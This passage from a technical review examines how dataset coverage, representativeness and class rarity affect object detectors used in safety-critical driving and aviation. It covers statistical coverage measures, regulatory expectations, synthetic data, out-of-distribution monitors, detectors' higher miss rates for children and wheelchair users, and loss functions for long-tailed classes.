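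The count leaves out any parameter or value missing from the list. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for RailSem19, a collection of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. The images contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. The test images showed sunny, cloudy or rainy weather but no fog, and fog was not among the labels. Sahu and Carlan trained a network to mark the railway track and other parts of the scene pixel by pixel, then added artificial fog to all 1,000 test images. The average IoU between the predicted and annotated areas fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent. Although the network performed segmentation rather than detection, the coverage figure would have been just as high for a detector.

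### Completeness and representativeness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data is complete and representative. Data is complete if it contains the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if their proportions match those specified for the ODD. A dataset with equal numbers of foggy and clear images may be complete, but it is not representative of a place where fog is rare.

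Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses an example to show how the proportions of classes in a test set affect measured accuracy. A classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for each class to match Germany's ratio. As in training, though, weighting cannot make up for a class with no examples.

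To measure how far a dataset's proportions are from the intended ones, engineers can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of condition $x$ in use and $Q(x)$ its share in the data. The divergence is 0 when all the shares agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a detector will work in clear weather 70 percent of the time, in rain 20 percent and in fog 10 percent, while its dataset is 90 percent clear, 9 percent rainy and 1 percent foggy. Then

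$$D_{\text{KL}}=0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.09}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}=-0.176+0.160+0.230=0.21$$

Fog contributes the most, although it makes up only a tenth of use, because its share in the data is ten times too small.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for these values in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one below 0.15 as good. Between 0.15 and 0.30, as in the weather example, they recommend collecting more data for the under-represented conditions. They treat a value of 0.5 or more as a fail. These limits are the researchers' own guidance, since EASA sets none.

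The divergence does not reliably detect complete gaps. If the dataset has no foggy images, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty condition a share of one in a million. With 91 percent clear images, 9 percent rainy ones and no fog, the divergence is then 1.13, which clearly fails. But if fog makes up only 0.1 percent of use and the other shares match, a dataset with no fog scores about 0.006, which is excellent on the same scale. The researchers therefore require at least one example in every value range of a parameter before they accept a divergence score.

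### Why the chi-squared test failed

A more familiar way to compare proportions is the chi-squared test, which EASA lists among the suitable methods. It compares the observed count $O_i$ in each range with the count $np_i$ expected among $n$ examples:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

A large chi-squared value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a deviation. But the value also grows in proportion to $n$ when the percentages stay the same. Suppose half the data should come from daytime and the actual share is 50.2 percent. With 1,000 examples, chi-squared is 0.016, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two categories. With 1.97 million examples it is 31.5, and the data fail the test over a difference of no practical importance.

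Stefani and colleagues encountered this problem with data from VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. Like the completeness study, their study concerns collision avoidance and uses no images. They examined the time until the aircraft are closest, which their simulations had spread almost evenly over its range. The divergence from an even spread was 0.0002, yet the chi-squared test rejected the data however many intervals they used. They replaced the test with Cramér's V, which here equals $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$ and so does not grow with the size of the dataset. Its value was 0.0013, and anything below 0.1 counts as excellent.

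The test also assumes independent examples, but rows recorded moments apart in the same simulated flight are not independent. Video frames from a car have the same problem. A million frames may contain only a few thousand distinct scenes, so the test would overstate how much information the data contains.

The two replacement measures can give conflicting results. For the difference in altitude, the data covered 90 percent of the ranges but lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad bell curve extending to 2,800 feet on either side. The divergence of 1.04 was a fail, but the Cramér's V of 0.17 counts as good. Stefani and colleagues chose the target curve by expert judgement and acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small differences, so the target may be partly at fault. A developer of a street detector faces the same difficulty, because they cannot tell whether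 fog in 1 percent of the images is too little without knowing how often the cars will meet fog.

### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* tells developers to keep test data separate from training data. For safety-related uses, the two sets should have no data point in common. Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. Developers should also test unusual conditions within the ODD, such as snow and fog for computer vision, as well as inputs from outside it. Stefani and colleagues read the guidance as expecting pairwise coverage of parameter combinations, which is much less demanding than filling all 76,416 cells.

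The guidance is a concept paper that describes how EASA expects developers to show compliance. EASA then formally proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's abilities, even when nothing has broken. According to Sahu and Carlan, the 2022 edition requires training, validation and test data to approximate the real world well, but gives no practical guidance on collecting it. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend its own parameters and limits.

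### Whether people choose the right parameters

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to measuring coverage against a list of conditions such as weather, light and road type. They argue that people choose parameters that matter to people, while a network processes arrays of numbers and may have difficulty with quite different things. For example, a YOLOv5 detector labels street art on a building as a bus, and such a list would not have led anyone to test murals. They fear that covering the list thoroughly will create false confidence. They propose instead to probe the trained model to find out where it is reliable, and to describe those limits in terms that safety engineers can use. Engineers would then retrain it only where a gap is dangerous and the rest of the system cannot compensate. Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether this is feasible, since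 someone would have to translate the network's internal states into real-world conditions.

One reply is that parameters defined by people do identify many real weaknesses. Fog worsened the railway network's performance, and when Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the test images for a classifier of German traffic signs, the share of stop signs it missed rose from 3.3 to 32.6 percent. Operators also need evidence about conditions such as snow to decide whether to send vehicles out in them. Stefani and colleagues accept that their check does not measure coverage of what the network has learned, and they recommend checking both kinds of coverage. The network may represent two situations almost identically even though they look different to people, or very differently even though they look similar.

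Sahu and Carlan tried the second kind on the traffic-sign classifier. They recorded which combinations of neurons became active on the test images, then altered images to produce the missing combinations. The classifier missed 98 percent of the stop signs in the altered images. An unusual combination of active neurons points to something the network handles badly, but this result is hard to act on because nothing shows that cameras will ever record such images. Fog, by contrast, does occur on roads, though a given network may cope with it.

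Engineers can also test their choice of parameters by splitting a cell in two, for example into drizzle and heavy rain. If the miss rates differ sharply, the distinction belongs in the list. The National Academies suggest having several teams draw up the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are sound. This can catch careless omissions, but teams with the same training may all overlook the same case, such as murals.

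### Collecting the missing images

Engineers can see from an empty cell what data to collect, but not how much. The National Academies recommend estimating the amount from a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes as training data is added. These curves often follow a regular pattern. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of objects in fog after training on 1,000 foggy images and 16 percent after 2,000. Doubling the data has cut the miss rate by a fifth. If this pattern continues, reaching about 5 percent will take 64,000 images. The developers can then decide whether to pay for those images or reduce the risk in another way, such as driving more slowly in fog. A curve that has flattened suggests that the remaining errors have other causes, such as unreadable images or inconsistent annotations.

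Some empty cells are not worth filling. Sahu and Carlan give the example of a program that looks only for missing combinations and may list sunshine, snow and a rainbow in one picture as a gap. They advise judging each gap by how likely the situation is and how hard it would be to photograph. They also keep new test images mainly if adding them lowers the measured performance, since the drop shows that the images expose a weakness. The resulting test set is good for finding faults, but its average score no longer estimates the miss rate in use.

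If developers collect data to fix a gap that a test revealed, they have used the test to guide training. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set. Otherwise, they could keep improving the detector on the conditions in their test set while other gaps remain.

### Synthetic images

Simulators and image generators can produce images of conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph. They can also supply the bounding boxes automatically, because the developers specify where each object goes. But synthetic images differ from real ones in ways that affect training.

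In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) trained the same detector, YOLOv8m, from scratch on 10,000 real COCO photographs and on each of 18 synthetic sets of the same size. An image generator produced the synthetic sets from the layouts of the real photographs, so the objects and their positions were nearly the same. The detector reached an AP of 24.6 with the real images and between 11.0 and 19.9 with the synthetic ones.

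Most of the variation among the synthetic sets came from one setting, which controls how strictly the generator follows its instructions. AP ranged from 17.6 to 19.9 at the lowest value and from 11.0 to 12.4 at the highest. Poor results from one synthetic set may therefore be due to the setting rather than the method.

The experiment does not show how well synthetic images fill a gap in coverage. A team with no foggy photographs cannot use real ones instead, and would add synthetic foggy images to its real clear-weather images rather than replace them. On the other hand, Nam and colleagues adapted their generator to COCO's own photographs, and such a team has no foggy photographs to adapt it to.

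The quick quality check that Nam and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It compares each synthetic set with real images that have a similar number and size of objects, instead of training a detector on the set. On COCO, its ranking of the training sets had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the detectors' AP (1 is perfect), and it took 13 minutes per set instead of 1.3 hours. The real images don't need human annotations, but they must come from the conditions of use. Even a few hundred unannotated foggy photographs would therefore help in choosing among synthetic sets and in testing the finished detector.

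### Recognising unfamiliar inputs during use

Since some gaps will remain, many designs add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* evaluates the image-quality monitor described earlier using AUROC, the percent chance that the monitor rates a random degraded image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50. With the YOLOv10-m detector, the monitor scored 89 on the mildest artificial damage and 97 on the most severe. Measures based on detectors' own confidence or uncertainty scored at most 55 and 78, respectively.

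The monitor did worse on real weather, scoring between 64 and 91 in seven tests on heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog from three driving datasets. Adding artificial weather to its training raised the range to between 72 and 97. This is some evidence that synthetic images can help cover a real gap, although the tests were of a monitor, not a detector.

Even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of foggy images and wrongly flags 10 percent of clear ones. If 20 images in 1,000 are foggy, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more foggy images. A new camera may also require a new threshold.

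Monitors miss things for several reasons. A monitor that measures image quality will not react to a sharp, well-lit picture of an unknown vehicle. Monitors for new kinds of object can miss differences that the network never learned to represent, as with the car painted on a wall. The National Academies point out that these monitors are also hard to train or test properly, because once developers have collected images of an unfamiliar object, they will usually want to train the detector on them. Developers can hold back some known unusual objects for testing, but the results apply to future ones only if they resemble those held back, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

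Sahu and Carlan tested a monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of active neurons. Among the snowy images it let through, the classifier missed 7.9 percent of stop signs, compared with 32.6 percent without the monitor. The improvement comes from rejecting difficult images, so a car would still need another way to handle those. The remaining misses are more serious than the rejections because the monitor gives no warning of them.

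Developers can annotate the flagged images and use them for retraining. To find inputs that the monitor fails to flag, they also need other sources, such as crash reports and recordings of moments when a driver took over.

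## Why detectors fail more often on rare cases

A rare case appears in the training data, but only a few times. It may be a rare class, such as "wheelchair" in a dataset that labels wheelchairs. It may also be a rare variant of a common class, such as a wheelchair user labeled "person", or a deer lying on the road with its legs folded. Whether a case is a rare class or a rare variant depends on how people annotated the images.

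Training affects rare variants of a common class differently from rare classes. Photographs of adults raise the "pedestrian" score of anything that looks like a person, so they also help the detector find children, a rare variant. Examples of a common class, by contrast, lower the scores of a rare class. In testing, a rare class has its own average precision (AP), while errors on a rare variant are counted in the AP of the class it belongs to, where they are easy to miss.

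### The trade in the average loss

Suppose the training data contains 9,900 common objects and 100 rare ones, and training has to settle on one of two models. Model A gets 5 percent of the common objects and 50 percent of the rare ones wrong. Model B gets 5.5 percent and 10 percent wrong. Their expected numbers of mistakes are

$$A:\;0.05\times9{,}900+0.50\times100=545\qquad B:\;0.055\times9{,}900+0.10\times100=554.5$$

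Model B makes 40 fewer mistakes on rare objects but 49.5 more on common ones, so an average over all objects favours Model A. Training minimises a loss rather than a count of mistakes, but the loss is also an average over examples and favours common cases in the same way. The National Academies describe this as statistical learning trading accuracy on rare cases for a low overall error rate.

B makes fewer mistakes than A once rare objects make up more than about 1.2 percent of the total. If they make up 10 percent of the objects in use, A gets 9.5 percent of all objects wrong and B about 6 percent. Training still led to A because only 1 percent of the training objects were rare.

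A third model with error rates of 5 and 10 percent would make 505 mistakes, fewer than either of the other two. The trade is therefore necessary only when no such model is achievable. The network may be too small to represent it, which is a constraint for a detector that has to run in milliseconds, or training may stop before finding it. Some images are also ambiguous. If a distant wheelchair user looks exactly like someone sitting on a bench, any answer will be wrong for one of them, and the more common answer gives the lower average error.

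### When too few examples are enough to explain the failure

A large network trained for long enough can often fit nearly all its training images, including the rare ones, without sacrificing accuracy on some to do better on others. It can still fail on new rare objects, because ten photographs of wheelchairs do not show what all wheelchairs have in common. Engineers can find out why a detector fails on rare objects by testing it on the rare training examples. If it gets half of these wrong, it has too little capacity or training, or the images are ambiguous. If it gets them all right but fails on half of the new ones, it had too few examples.

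Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, measured the effect of having fewer training examples while keeping the classes in roughly the same proportions. They trained Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, on random subsets of COCO's 118,000 training images, and retuned the training settings for each subset. AP, here measured on the outlines, fell from 36.4 with all the images to 9.8 with 1,000. Even in the smallest subset, 89 percent of the classes had more than 20 labelled objects, which was evidently far too few for this detector.

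### Feldman's argument for memorising single examples

At the extreme, a variant appears in the training data only once. Ignoring such an example might seem sensible, since one photograph could be a fluke. Vitaly Feldman argued the opposite in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper on classification formally published in 2020. He defined memorisation by comparing models trained with and without the example:

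$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h_S(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h_S$ is a model trained on the whole dataset $S$, $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$, and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training. An ordinary photograph of a car scores about 0, because the model would label it correctly even without training on it. If models label an odd photograph correctly 95 percent of the time when they trained on it, and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the photograph scores 0.85.

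Feldman's argument starts from the long tail of image collections: many variants that are each very rare but together make up a sizeable share of all images. Suppose there are 1,000 variants, each accounting for one image in 10,000, and a training set of 10,000 images. About 368 variants will appear exactly once, about 368 will not appear at all, and the rest will appear more than once. The variants that appear once in training will make up about 3.7 percent of the images the detector processes in use. A learning method that does not fit single examples will get most of these images wrong, while one that memorises single examples can get many right, provided that the new images resemble the memorised ones. Some single examples come from variants so rare that they will never recur, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, and memorising them does little harm.

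If this argument is right, anything that keeps a network from fitting individual examples, such as small size or short training, will mainly hurt its performance on rare cases. But a detector that memorises its few examples, such as the three foggy photographs, may still fail on new ones.

A model can also learn a wrong label only by memorising it, and *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones look the same when judged by how much training on each example changes the model's answer for that example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later proof that reaches a conclusion similar to Feldman's by another route, but considers it unclear whether the assumptions behind such results hold for typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*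 (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

### LVIS and its frequency groups

COCO is a poor test of rare classes because its developers chose 80 common ones. Gupta and colleagues built LVIS (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation) from the same photographs by asking annotators to name any objects they could find. They kept a name only if two people had chosen it independently. In 5,000 images they found 977 classes, half of which had nine or fewer labelled objects. Annotating more images adds examples of the known classes but also uncovers new rare ones, so the set of rare classes shrinks only slowly.

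LVIS calls a class "rare" if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, "common" if it appears in 11 to 100 and "frequent" if it appears in more than 100. The first public release had 1,230 classes, about three quarters of which appeared in 100 training images or fewer. The current version has 1,203 classes and 100,000 training images, and *MosaicFusion* (2023) gives the split as 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent classes.

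LVIS averages AP over classes, so a class with five training images counts as much as "person". An ordinary training loss weights by object rather than by class, so a detector can have a low loss and still score badly on LVIS. The first baseline, a Mask R-CNN trained by Gupta and colleagues, scored 27.9 AP on frequent classes, 20.9 on common ones and 3.4 on rare ones.

The rare classes scored 3.4 only when low-confidence boxes were kept. Under the standard rule, which discards every box with confidence below 0.05, they scored 0.8. The detector had therefore found some of the rare objects but given them confidence below 0.05.

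### How common classes push down the scores of rare ones

Scarcity does not fully account for those low scores. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*, traced part of the problem to the way a classifier with many classes learns. For each candidate box, the network computes a raw score $z_j$ for every class $j$ and turns it into a probability $p_j=1/(1+e^{-z_j})$. If the correct class is $c$, the cross-entropy loss for this candidate is

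$$\ell=-\log p_c-\sum_{j\neq c}\log(1-p_j)$$

The loss falls when the correct class gets a higher probability and also when any other class gets a lower one. Its gradient with respect to each raw score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}p_j-1 & \text{if } j=c\\ p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training moves each score a small step against its gradient, so the score of the correct class rises in proportion to $1-p_c$ and the score of every other class falls in proportion to its own probability. The gradient has the same form for softmax, the other common choice, which makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1.

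Take "unicycle" as a rare class and "bicycle" as a common one, and suppose that the network gives both kinds of object a unicycle probability of 0.1. A unicycle in the training data pushes the unicycle score up by 0.9 units, and a bicycle pushes it down by 0.1. Nine bicycles cancel one unicycle. As long as the network cannot tell the two apart, the pushes balance when

$$n_{\text{uni}}(1-p)=n_{\text{bi}}\,p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{n_{\text{uni}}}{n_{\text{uni}}+n_{\text{bi}}}$$

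With 10 unicycles and 990 bicycles, the probability settles at 0.01, and a detector with any ordinary confidence threshold will never report a unicycle.

In one sense 0.01 is the right answer, since only one in a hundred of these look-alikes is a unicycle. But until the network can separate the classes, each bicycle lowers the unicycle score of anything that shares its features, such as spokes, a saddle and a rider. The network depends on the few unicycles to learn the features that distinguish them. Once it has learned these, bicycles get a unicycle probability near zero, and the gradient $p_j$ shrinks with it.

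Tan and colleagues measured these pushes in the last layer of a detector trained on LVIS. On average, the upward push was larger than the downward push for frequent classes and smaller for rare ones. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) reports the ratio of upward to downward pushes accumulated over training. This ratio was close to 1 for the classes with the most examples and close to 0 for those with the fewest.

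Such measurements do not prove that the downward pushes cause the failures, but an experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They switched off most of the downward pushes that rare and common classes received from objects of other classes, while keeping those from the background. With the same images and network, a Mask R-CNN's AP rose from 7.2 to 11.3 on rare classes and fell from 25.4 to 25.1 on frequent ones. Suppression must therefore have caused part of the original gap, and hardly any of that part was needed to maintain accuracy on frequent classes. The remaining gap of 14 points suggests that scarcity matters more, although the classes may also differ in how hard they are to recognise.

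### Rare classes in the detectors of 2025 and 2026

On LVIS, the gap between rare and frequent classes has closed for the strongest open-vocabulary detectors. The first row of the table is the 2019 baseline, the next four are from *VL-SAM-v3*, and the last is from *ExDet* (2026), which describes a method for detecting classes without annotated examples.

| Detector | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
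| Mask R-CNN (2019) | 3.4 | 20.9 | 27.9 |
| Grounding DINO, small version | 10.1 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| LLMDet, large version | 31.6 | 38.8 | 50.2 |
| SAM 3 | 54.9 | 51.1 | 55.1 |
| SAM 3 with VL-SAM-v3 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| ExDet, largest version | 40.1 | 37.0 | 38.2 |

The 2019 figures are for outlines and an earlier version of LVIS, so small differences from the later rows mean little. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the AP of any single rare class is unstable because the test images contain few examples of it. Still, the 24-point gap has disappeared, and not only for SAM 3. *VL-DINO* reports 41.8 on rare classes for its larger model, against 40.2 on all classes.

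LVIS calls a class rare if it appears in few LVIS training images, but the open-vocabulary detectors learned from other, usually much larger collections, in which the same class may be plentiful. Their results therefore do not show that detectors can now learn a class from ten photographs. ExDet, for example, uses a version of the benchmark in which detectors train without any annotations of the rare classes, yet it scores slightly higher on these than on the frequent ones. Its ability to detect them must come from other data, chiefly the captioned images used to train its backbone. LLMDet accepts text prompts but still has a gap of almost 19 points, so accepting them is not enough to close it.

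The gap remains wide in three-dimensional detection for self-driving cars, where outside data is scarcer. These detectors use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, sometimes with cameras. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, tested such detectors on all the annotated classes of nuScenes, a driving dataset, and have since added newer models. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines lidar and cameras, scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, scores 0.1 on children and 0.1 on strollers.

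Results on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, are similar. In *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025), the detector with the highest overall score scores 75.9 on pedestrians, 39.5 on strollers and 7.8 on wheelchairs. Other detectors in the comparison score between 0.1 and 17.1 on wheelchairs.

Detectors fail on rare objects partly because there are few examples to learn from, but Ma and colleagues point out that many of these objects are also small and reflect few laser pulses, so even people struggle to recognise them from lidar alone. *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports poor results on wheelchairs, strollers and dogs "despite significant amounts of training data". However, there may be less data than the number of boxes suggests. Scenes last 15 seconds and have ten annotated frames per second, so a single wheelchair can account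 for 150 boxes.

A low AP on a rare class doesn't always mean the detector missed the object. If it draws a box around a child and calls it an adult, the AP for "child" falls, but a car would still brake. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a second score that penalizes confusion between related classes less. Studies that ignore labels and count the people a detector misses give more direct evidence of danger.

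### Children and wheelchair users

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street images from four test sets. They labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set.

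| Detector | Adults missed (%) | Children missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 |

Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, although it was one of the two best overall of the eight detectors tested. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63 percent for children and 38 percent for adults. None of the eight is recent, so today's rates may well be lower.

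An older comparison, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found the same pattern in all 24 of the most accurate methods, which missed children more often than adults. According to the paper, children may be scarce in the training images, partly because people collect street photographs during working hours, when children are in school. Children may also be harder to detect because they are smaller and more often run, play or bend down.

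The results of Li and colleagues fit both explanations. In their data, children had smaller boxes than adults, and the pedestrians the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. Comparing children with adults whose boxes have the same height would help separate the effect of size from that of scarcity. Minority groups did not always have higher miss rates. In the one test set with skin-tone labels, people with dark skin made up 22 percent of the labelled pedestrians, and the detectors missed them about as often as people with light skin (29.7 and 30.2 percent).

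Pose is a clearer case in which frequency cannot explain the errors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines detectors trained on CityPersons, a collection of street images. Every detector missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common. The detectors also had more trouble with people whose legs were together, as is typical when waiting at a crossing. A bent arm or a stride may make a person's outline easier to recognise.

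One experiment suggests that detectors can recognise wheelchair users well when examples are plentiful. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and annotated more than 28,000 frames. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people. All seven scored higher on people in self-propelled wheelchairs than on unaided pedestrians. YOLOX, the best overall, reached an AP of 72.2 on these wheelchair users and 44.1 on unaided pedestrians, but only 8.8 on people with canes.

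Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard for a camera-based detector to recognise, which makes their scarcity in training data a more plausible reason for failures elsewhere. But the experiment was easy. The volunteers were students sharing three wheelchairs, and all the filming took place in one car park on one day, so the test images closely resembled the training images. The score for canes was low mostly because a cane is thin and the detectors often labelled its user as an ordinary pedestrian. That error is serious in a study of how people with canes cross roads, but much less serious in a car, which has to stop for both.

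### Why tests overlook rare failures

Such failures barely change overall figures. In Li and colleagues' data, adding children to the adults raises the average miss rate only from 23.8 to about 24.3 percent. A dataset's choice of classes can also hide the problem. The standard nuScenes benchmark merges adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one pedestrian class. Ma and colleagues criticise this because adults dominate the result.

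Reporting rare cases separately solves this only if the test contains enough of them. The National Academies note that formal methods of verification do not scale to large neural networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of wheelchair users. The probability that it misses none in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

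$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in 3,000 encounters can say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent. A single miss would raise that bound to about 0.16 percent. The rule is too rough for ten encounters, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent even if the detector misses nothing.

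If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a random test set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten wheelchair users, and testers would need about three million pedestrians to get 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users. To support the target of one error in a billion that George Pappas mentioned, they would need three billion encounters without a miss.

The encounters must also be independent, which video frames are not. At 150 frames per wheelchair user, 3,000 frames show only 20 different people. If the detector finds all 20, the bound is 14 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

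Testers can reach useful numbers sooner by seeking out rare cases. Sharma, Hade and Tian, in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, collected public images of children, elderly people and people with disabilities because existing datasets contain too few of them. Such a sample covers only the groups that someone thought to include, and it may differ from the people a car will encounter, just as students in borrowed wheelchairs differ from everyday wheelchair users.

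## Methods for improving detection of rare cases

The simplest way to give rare classes more influence on training is to show their images more often. Gupta and colleagues tested this on LVIS with a method called repeat-factor sampling. If class $c$ appears in a share $f_c$ of the training images, its repeat factor is

$$r_c=\max\left(1,\sqrt{t/f_c}\right)$$

Each image takes the highest repeat factor of any class in it, and training shows the image that many times per pass, on average. The best threshold $t$ tested was 0.001, so only images containing a class that appears in fewer than one image in 1,000 are shown extra times.

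For a rare class that appears in 5 of LVIS's 100,000 training images and a common class that appears in 50, the factors are

$$r_{\text{rare}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.00005}}\approx4.5\qquad r_{\text{common}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.0005}}\approx1.4$$

If the images of these two classes contain no rarer class, the first class appears about 22 times per training pass instead of 5, and the second about 71 times instead of 50. The second class is then about three times as frequent as the first, rather than ten times.

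Gupta and colleagues trained a Mask R-CNN five times with each setting on the first release of LVIS. Repeating images that contain rare classes raised the average AP from 3.2 to 13.4 on rare classes and from 21.3 to 23.2 on common ones, but lowered it from 27.7 to 27.1 on frequent ones. A more aggressive method, which picks a class at random and then an image containing it, did worse than repetition on all three groups, with APs of 8.5, 19.0 and 22.3. The release had 57,000 training images and 1,230 classes, so this method showed the network each class about 46 times per pass, even if the class had only one image. The network probably memorised such images without learning much about the class.

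Rare-class scores depend on the size of the test set. Gupta and colleagues found that one of their detectors averaged 11.5 on rare classes in random samples of 5,000 test images, but scored 8.8 on all 20,000. They reproduced this bias in a simulation. Comparisons between methods are therefore reliable only when they use the same test images.

Repeating images by class doesn't help with a rare variant within a class, such as children in a dataset that labels everyone "pedestrian", unless engineers first label that variant separately. The losses below that treat rare and frequent classes differently have the same limitation.

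### Changing the loss

Focal loss deals with a different imbalance, the one between objects and background. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it together with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that examines about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, of which only a few contain objects. Most background boxes are easy to classify, but their small losses add up. Focal loss therefore multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the correct answer:

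$$\text{FL}(p_t)=-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is usually 2. Suppose an image has 1,000 background boxes with a $p_t$ of 0.9 and one object with a $p_t$ of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background adds 105 to the loss and the object adds 2.3. Under focal loss, the background adds 1.05 and the object adds 1.9. On COCO, focal loss reached an AP of 34.0, while the best fixed weighting of objects against background reached 31.1.

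Focal loss shrinks the gradients of easy examples by the same rule for every class. In the earlier example, a network cannot yet tell 10 unicycles from 990 bicycles. Under cross-entropy, the unicycle probability settles at 0.01 and the bicycle probability at 0.99. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ moves them to about 0.15 and 0.85, so the detector still labels them all as bicycles. *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for classifying whole images. On classes with fewer than 20 training images, accuracy was 7.7 percent with cross-entropy and 7.8 percent with focal loss.

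Equalization loss, the method Tan and colleagues used in the experiment on suppressed rare classes, removes one specific part of the gradient. It multiplies the loss term for class $j$ by

$$w_j=1-E\,T_j\,(1-y_j)$$

$E$ is 1 if the candidate box contains an object and 0 if it contains background. $T_j$ is 1 if class $j$ is rarer than a threshold, and $y_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct class. A bicycle then no longer lowers the score for a rare class such as unicycle, but an empty patch of road still does. Tan and colleagues kept the background term because a rare class without negative examples would produce many false alarms.

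Removing the bicycle's push entirely has a drawback, since the network also needs to learn that a bicycle is not a unicycle. Seesaw loss scales the push instead. For an object of class $i$, it multiplies the term that lowers the score of class $j$ by

$$S_{ij}=\min\left(1,\Big(\frac{N_j}{N_i}\Big)^{0.8}\right)\times\max\left(1,\Big(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of objects of each class seen so far in training and $\sigma$ the predicted probability. With 990 bicycles and 10 unicycles, the first factor is 0.025, which cuts the push to about a fortieth. If the network gives a bicycle a unicycle probability of 0.6 and a bicycle probability of only 0.2, the second factor is 9 and restores part of the push. Wang and colleagues score background separately. If it were one of the classes, it would be by far the most frequent, and the first factor would almost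 switch off its push against false alarms.

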